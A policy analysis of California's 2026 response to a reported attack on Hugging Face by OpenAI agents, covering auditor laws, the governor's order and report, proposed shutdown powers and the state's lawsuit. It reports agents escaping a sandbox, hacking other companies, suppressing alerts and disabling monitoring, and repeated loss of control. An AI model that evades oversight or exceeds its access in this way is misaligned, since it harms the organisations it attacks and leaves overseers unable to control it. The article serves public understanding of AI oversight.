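In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California for more regulation. A year earlier, the company had wanted the state to accept a federal or EU commitment instead of compliance with state rules. After the attack, OpenAI could expect stricter rules anyway, and rules for every frontier developer would also bind its competitors.

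Newsom's position changed more. Between September and November he signed two laws on AI auditors, ordered a review of SB 53, and released proposals that include the outside audits and the shutdown capability he had vetoed in 2024. The proposals will have no legal force unless the Legislature enacts them.

### Two laws about auditors

On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The laws regulate AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit, as Mondaq's legal commentary *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* makes clear. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the laws as a way to keep AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology, but its headline overstates what they require.

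From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from offering, selling or carrying out a "covered" AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must tell the agency which California laws they audit against and what procedures they follow, and must keep their reports for at least ten years.

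The independence rules bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or taking a job in which a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. If a manager responsible for OpenAI's safety tests left in March 2029 to join an auditing firm, the firm could not assign her to an audit of those tests until March 2030.

SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier. An organisation with enough technical expertise can apply to the state to become an independent verification organization, or IVO. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called IVOs "super-auditors" in its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, because they could judge whether a system went beyond the legal minimum. For example, if a developer promises in its SB 53 framework that outside biologists will test each new model, an ordinary auditor can check that they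 did, and an IVO should also be able to judge the quality of their tests.

Companies have some reason to volunteer for an audit because, according to Mondaq, it can help reduce their legal liability for harm under one of the two laws. This could encourage careful developers to invite scrutiny, but a superficial audit might weaken an injured person's case. Large frontier developers will have to hire auditors anyway, because Illinois requires a yearly audit.

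Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. That was a wider margin than SB 1047 or SB 53 achieved there, though developers had little reason to oppose SB 813 because it requires nothing of them.

These laws were not a response to the July attack. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July 2025, shows that the bill already contained an enrolment process for auditors. The 2026 laws provide a way to tell competent, independent auditors from other consultants. This was part of what was lacking when Wiener took the audits out of SB 53, but the laws still do not require anyone to hire an auditor.

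### Newsom's September order

Nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom asked his agencies how to make such checks compulsory. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that he had vetoed some of the measures he was now asking about. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists his earlier AI work at length, including the expert group he convened in 2024, but does not mention the veto.

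The order first speeds up the work on auditors. The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, whereas the June text of SB 813, as CalMatters summarised it, gave the agency until 1 January 2028. A second deadline, 1 December 2027, covers part of the agency's work on AB 1405. The order does not change the 2029 date for compulsory registration.

Newsom also gave the agency until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts. It had to consider the feasibility and likely effect of at least four ideas:

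- placing IVOs inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers, to carry out periodic audits and evaluations
- having independent bodies verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking regularly that it works
- adding loss-of-control incidents, such as the recent ones, to the events that companies must report.

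In his 2024 veto message, Newsom had asked for an empirical basis for regulation. As evidence, the order's preamble cites agents that defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. It also cites calls from company leaders to slow development. These incidents make his change of mind easier to defend on the evidence. The politics had also changed, since the public was alarmed and CalMatters described Newsom as a likely 2028 presidential candidate.

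The order does not cover whether developers should be liable for the harm their models cause, or whether the law should require reasonable care. The words "at least" allowed the agency to go beyond the four ideas, and it did, but only on other subjects.

### What the November report proposes

Newsom released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November with a summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Four outside experts advised on the report: Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich, who studies the governance of technology at Stanford; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

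The broadest proposal is for the state to set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. The governor's summary applies them to "all AI companies", but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu news agency coverage, limits them to major developers of advanced models. The narrower account is more plausible because the report deals only with catastrophic risk.

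A state minimum would address the complaint that SB 53 lets a company promise very little. Such a minimum is hard to write because a standard that named particular tests could soon be out of date. The agency deals with this by referring to national and international standards and leaving the detailed testing to the verifiers.

Verification would become mandatory. Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models throughout training, development and use, and give regulators unredacted findings. If a standard required that a model not give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the IVO would have to decide how to test for that and what result counted as a failure. Because this would give a private body a lot of power, the state would be able to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence or expertise.

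Auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit threatens that independence. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they get more work, CalMatters reports. The agency suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. The conflict is worse than in accounting because AI evaluators often have to rely on judgment, which makes their findings easier for clients to dispute. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who praised the report, noted that it leaves the Legislature to decide who pays and selects the auditors.

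The September order's proposal to place evaluators inside companies also survived, according to Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project. Such an evaluator might have asked OpenAI about the irregular behaviour the company noticed in May, two months before the attack.

Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and more kinds of event would count as incidents. The wider definition matters more than the deadline, because the deadline applies only to events that count as incidents. Bullock said the reporting proposals were close to what he would have recommended, but that much depends on the wording of the eventual bill.

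The agency would extend whistleblower protection to contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, and to former employees. Covering former employees is sensible, because people often speak up about a company only after leaving it.

Another recommendation would change which companies count as large frontier developers. Heavy spending on AI research would qualify a company regardless of its revenue, which would bring in well-funded laboratories that have few sales. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, welcomed the recommendation in a statement that the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) prints among other favourable reactions.

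### Shutting a model down

The report contains two separate shutdown proposals, which people tend to conflate by calling both a "kill switch." The first, which resembles SB 1047, would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency, under a containment plan that another party has verified.

The second would give state officials the power to order a shutdown themselves. According to UA.News, they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would work as follows:

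1. It takes effect at once, before any court has considered it.
2. The developer can challenge it and ask a judge to suspend it temporarily.
3. Officials have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, which may be less than a full shutdown.
4. They withdraw the order when the imminent danger has passed.
5. Cal OES investigates what happened and updates its safety guidance.

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge first. Issuing the order before a judge reviews it saves time, which is the main point of an emergency power, but the company suffers the effects of a mistaken order until a judge intervenes. CalMatters describes the power as a backstop for when a company refuses to contain its own system.

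The state might not learn of an incident in time to order a shutdown. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* dates the agents' recovered actions to between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test about a week later, so there would have been nobody to receive an order during the attack. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during a training run. The company detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. A developer would have 48 hours to file its report, so the state could have learned of the escape long after the reviewers acted.

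A state order would therefore do little against a fast attack. The requirement that a developer's own controls work is probably more useful for fast incidents. An order could matter against a slower danger, such as a company that keeps running a model after evaluators have found that it evades control. It could not reach copies of the model that other people had downloaded, and SB 1047's shutdown capability had the same limit. Bullock had expected the shutdown section to be "kind of silly" and was pleasantly surprised.

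### Limits on AI that designs its successors

The most novel proposal has no counterpart in SB 1047. It would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's summary defines as a model designing its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

The concern is that each generation of models could build the next faster than people can check it. Tests before release would not help much if the dangerous step happened inside the company. AVERI wants IVOs to make monitoring companies' internal use of models to build new ones their first priority.

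Bullock joked that the report bans recursive self-improvement on page six, but Newsom's summary describes only a power to limit it. The effect of that power would depend largely on how a statute defined recursive self-improvement. If the definition required the complete absence of human input, a company could have one engineer approve each step and argue that the limit did not apply, while a definition that covered any use of AI in AI research would include ordinary programming assistants. Disclosure of computing avoids some of this problem because a company can report a quantity without first deciding whether its work counts as self-improvement, though someone would still have to define which computing to include.

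### The proposals beside SB 1047

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | November 2026 proposals | Change from SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Reasonable care; state guidance not binding | Binding state minimum | Goes further on standards |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit by an auditor the developer hires | Continuing assessment by licensed IVOs | Revived and goes further |
| State's access to findings | Attorney General sees the full audit report on request | IVOs give regulators unredacted findings | Goes further |
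| Incident reports | 72 hours | 48 hours, for more events than SB 53 covers | Revived, with a shorter deadline |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers and officers | Contractors and former employees added to SB 53's rules | Largely revived |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Required, with a demonstration | Revived and goes further |
| State shutdown order | Only through a court | Officials order first, a court reviews afterwards | New |
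| AI that designs its successors | Nothing | Power to cap it; disclosure of computing | New |
| CalCompute | Depends on the state budget | A surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors | Revived, with a source of money |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | Not among the listed proposals | Still missing |
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | Not among the listed proposals | Still missing, though standards or a shutdown order could have a similar effect |
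| Damages after a disaster | Attorney General could seek them | Not among the listed proposals | Still missing |
| Customer checks by cloud operators | Yes | Not among the listed proposals | Still missing |

The proposals provide stronger preventive oversight than the bill Newsom vetoed. IVOs would be in regular contact with developers and would report to the state, whereas the final version of SB 1047 assigned no office to read what companies filed. Woodside also lists a power to require corrective action, which would let regulators respond to a bad finding without ordering a shutdown or filing a lawsuit.

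They are weaker on liability. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, made the same complaint about the working group's report. They feared that legislators would take its silence as a sign that Newsom would veto another liability bill, and they correctly predicted that progress on liability would stall until at least 2026. They also compared the use of an expert group to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and oil industries. That comparison looks too harsh now, because Newsom's second group recommended more intervention than SB 1047 proposed.

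Liability was the part of SB 1047 that united developers and investors most firmly against the bill, which is one reason to leave it out. Another is that IVOs can act before anybody is hurt. But a developer can pass every required test and still do great damage. The state would then have to rely on general law for compensation, and Bonta was already testing how far that law goes.

### Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI

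In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and in October his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. On 16 November, two days before Newsom released the report, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He argues that the attack "was entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

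IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the lawsuit's two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, a very old kind of legal wrong that covers conduct harming a community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory polluting a town's air.

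The nuisance claim looks harder to prove, because the July attack had one main victim and Hugging Face said the agents had reached only five customer datasets. The state therefore emphasises the danger to the public and argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could reply that a company has to test a model's hacking ability to find out what safeguards it needs. Bonta can accept that, since his complaint is about the conditions in which OpenAI ran the tests.

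The fraud allegations have firmer support if the state can prove its facts. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents by the time of the lawsuit. Most were probably much less serious than the Hugging Face attack, and the figure is not a count of successful intrusions. The state learned of the more than 50 other incidents because it investigated. A wider reporting duty would have required OpenAI to report at least some of them to Cal OES without a subpoena. It would also have given Cal OES many more reports to review, since these figures cover only one company.

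Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures against it. In October the company said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Disclosure laws are supposed to encourage this kind of candour, but companies may respond to the lawsuit by publishing less. They could also conclude that they should disclose more, because Bonta's main accusation is that OpenAI hid things.

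OpenAI has not conceded any violation. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company published after the attack and to its stronger safeguards. Similar failures at other companies may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal, but they are no defence to a claim that it misled the public about those precautions. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

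Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it end the alleged nuisance, and take away any profits it made from the conduct. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the total would be:

80 violations × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half of one maximum fine under SB 53. A court could reach a larger sum by counting violations another way, such as by the number of misleading statements. Even at the bottom of its range, SB 1047's maximum for a first violation equals 4,000 penalties of $2,500. The court-ordered changes probably matter more to the state than the other remedies. Profits are hard to attribute to an internal test.

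Opponents of SB 1047 can take some comfort from the case, since the state has sued a frontier developer without a special liability statute. It has not had to show that 50 people died, or that the attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. But the lawsuit came four months after the attack, and the judge will have no statutory list of considerations, like the one in SB 1047, for deciding whether a developer was careful. The case also does not compensate people who suffer losses, who would have to bring their own claims.

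Four nonprofits have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to try to freeze frontier development, according to *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026). If legislators don't write rules on dangerous development, plaintiffs will ask judges to write them, and judges are poorly placed to decide how fast an industry should move.

### Washington's alternative and the companies' response

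CalMatters reported in September that President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy" and remained committed to developing AI faster because of competition from China. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable.

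Both governments now accept that outsiders should examine AI companies' safety work, but they disagree about what happens if a company refuses or fails. California's agency would license the examiners, give regulators their findings and let officials act on them. Under the accord, a company that backs out risks mainly its reputation and the president's goodwill. That goodwill may matter a lot under this president, but it is a strange foundation for a safety regime because it would disappear if the president changed his mind or left office.

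The administration may also be exerting more control than its public position suggests. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a federal framework for AI models as a "de facto" licensing system, although in June Trump had forbidden agencies to impose licensing on AI products. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. California's proposals are public, so companies can read them and object.

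OpenAI's 2024 objection about federal expertise is stronger against emergency orders. A state official might have a few hours to decide whether there was compelling evidence that people were losing control of a model. IVOs could supply some of the missing expertise if enough qualified people are willing to work for them, but California would have to compete for those people with the laboratories, which pay very well.

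Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who had co-led Newsom's first expert group, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation. His statement did not commit Anthropic to state shutdown orders or a cap on recursive self-improvement, the two proposals that would interfere most with its business.

### The session that opens on 7 December

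In September, Newsom raised the idea of a special legislative session, and after the report appeared, AVERI urged him to call one. The reason was speed, since a bill passed in the regular session in autumn 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. Legislators could begin introducing bills when they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, but Newsom's time in office was nearly over.

His successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly after taking office in January. He wants to write "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority" into law, and said that trust comes from verification, "not pinky promises". His list did not include liability or a cap on recursive self-improvement. He also said he would adjust the plan if the evidence called for it, which leaves him room to drop the proposals that prove hardest to pass.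 He had supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign.

Andrew Freedman's organisation, Fathom, sponsored SB 813 and would see its idea become compulsory. He expects disputes over logistics, timing, cost and the powers of the states and the federal government. The dispute over state and federal powers could decide the matter, because the July and November versions of the FRONTIER Act treat stronger state laws very differently.

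Wiener will take part in that dispute from Congress. Voters elected him to Pelosi's seat in November, so another legislator will have to carry the bill in Sacramento. He has pledged to introduce federal AI safety legislation once he is sworn in.
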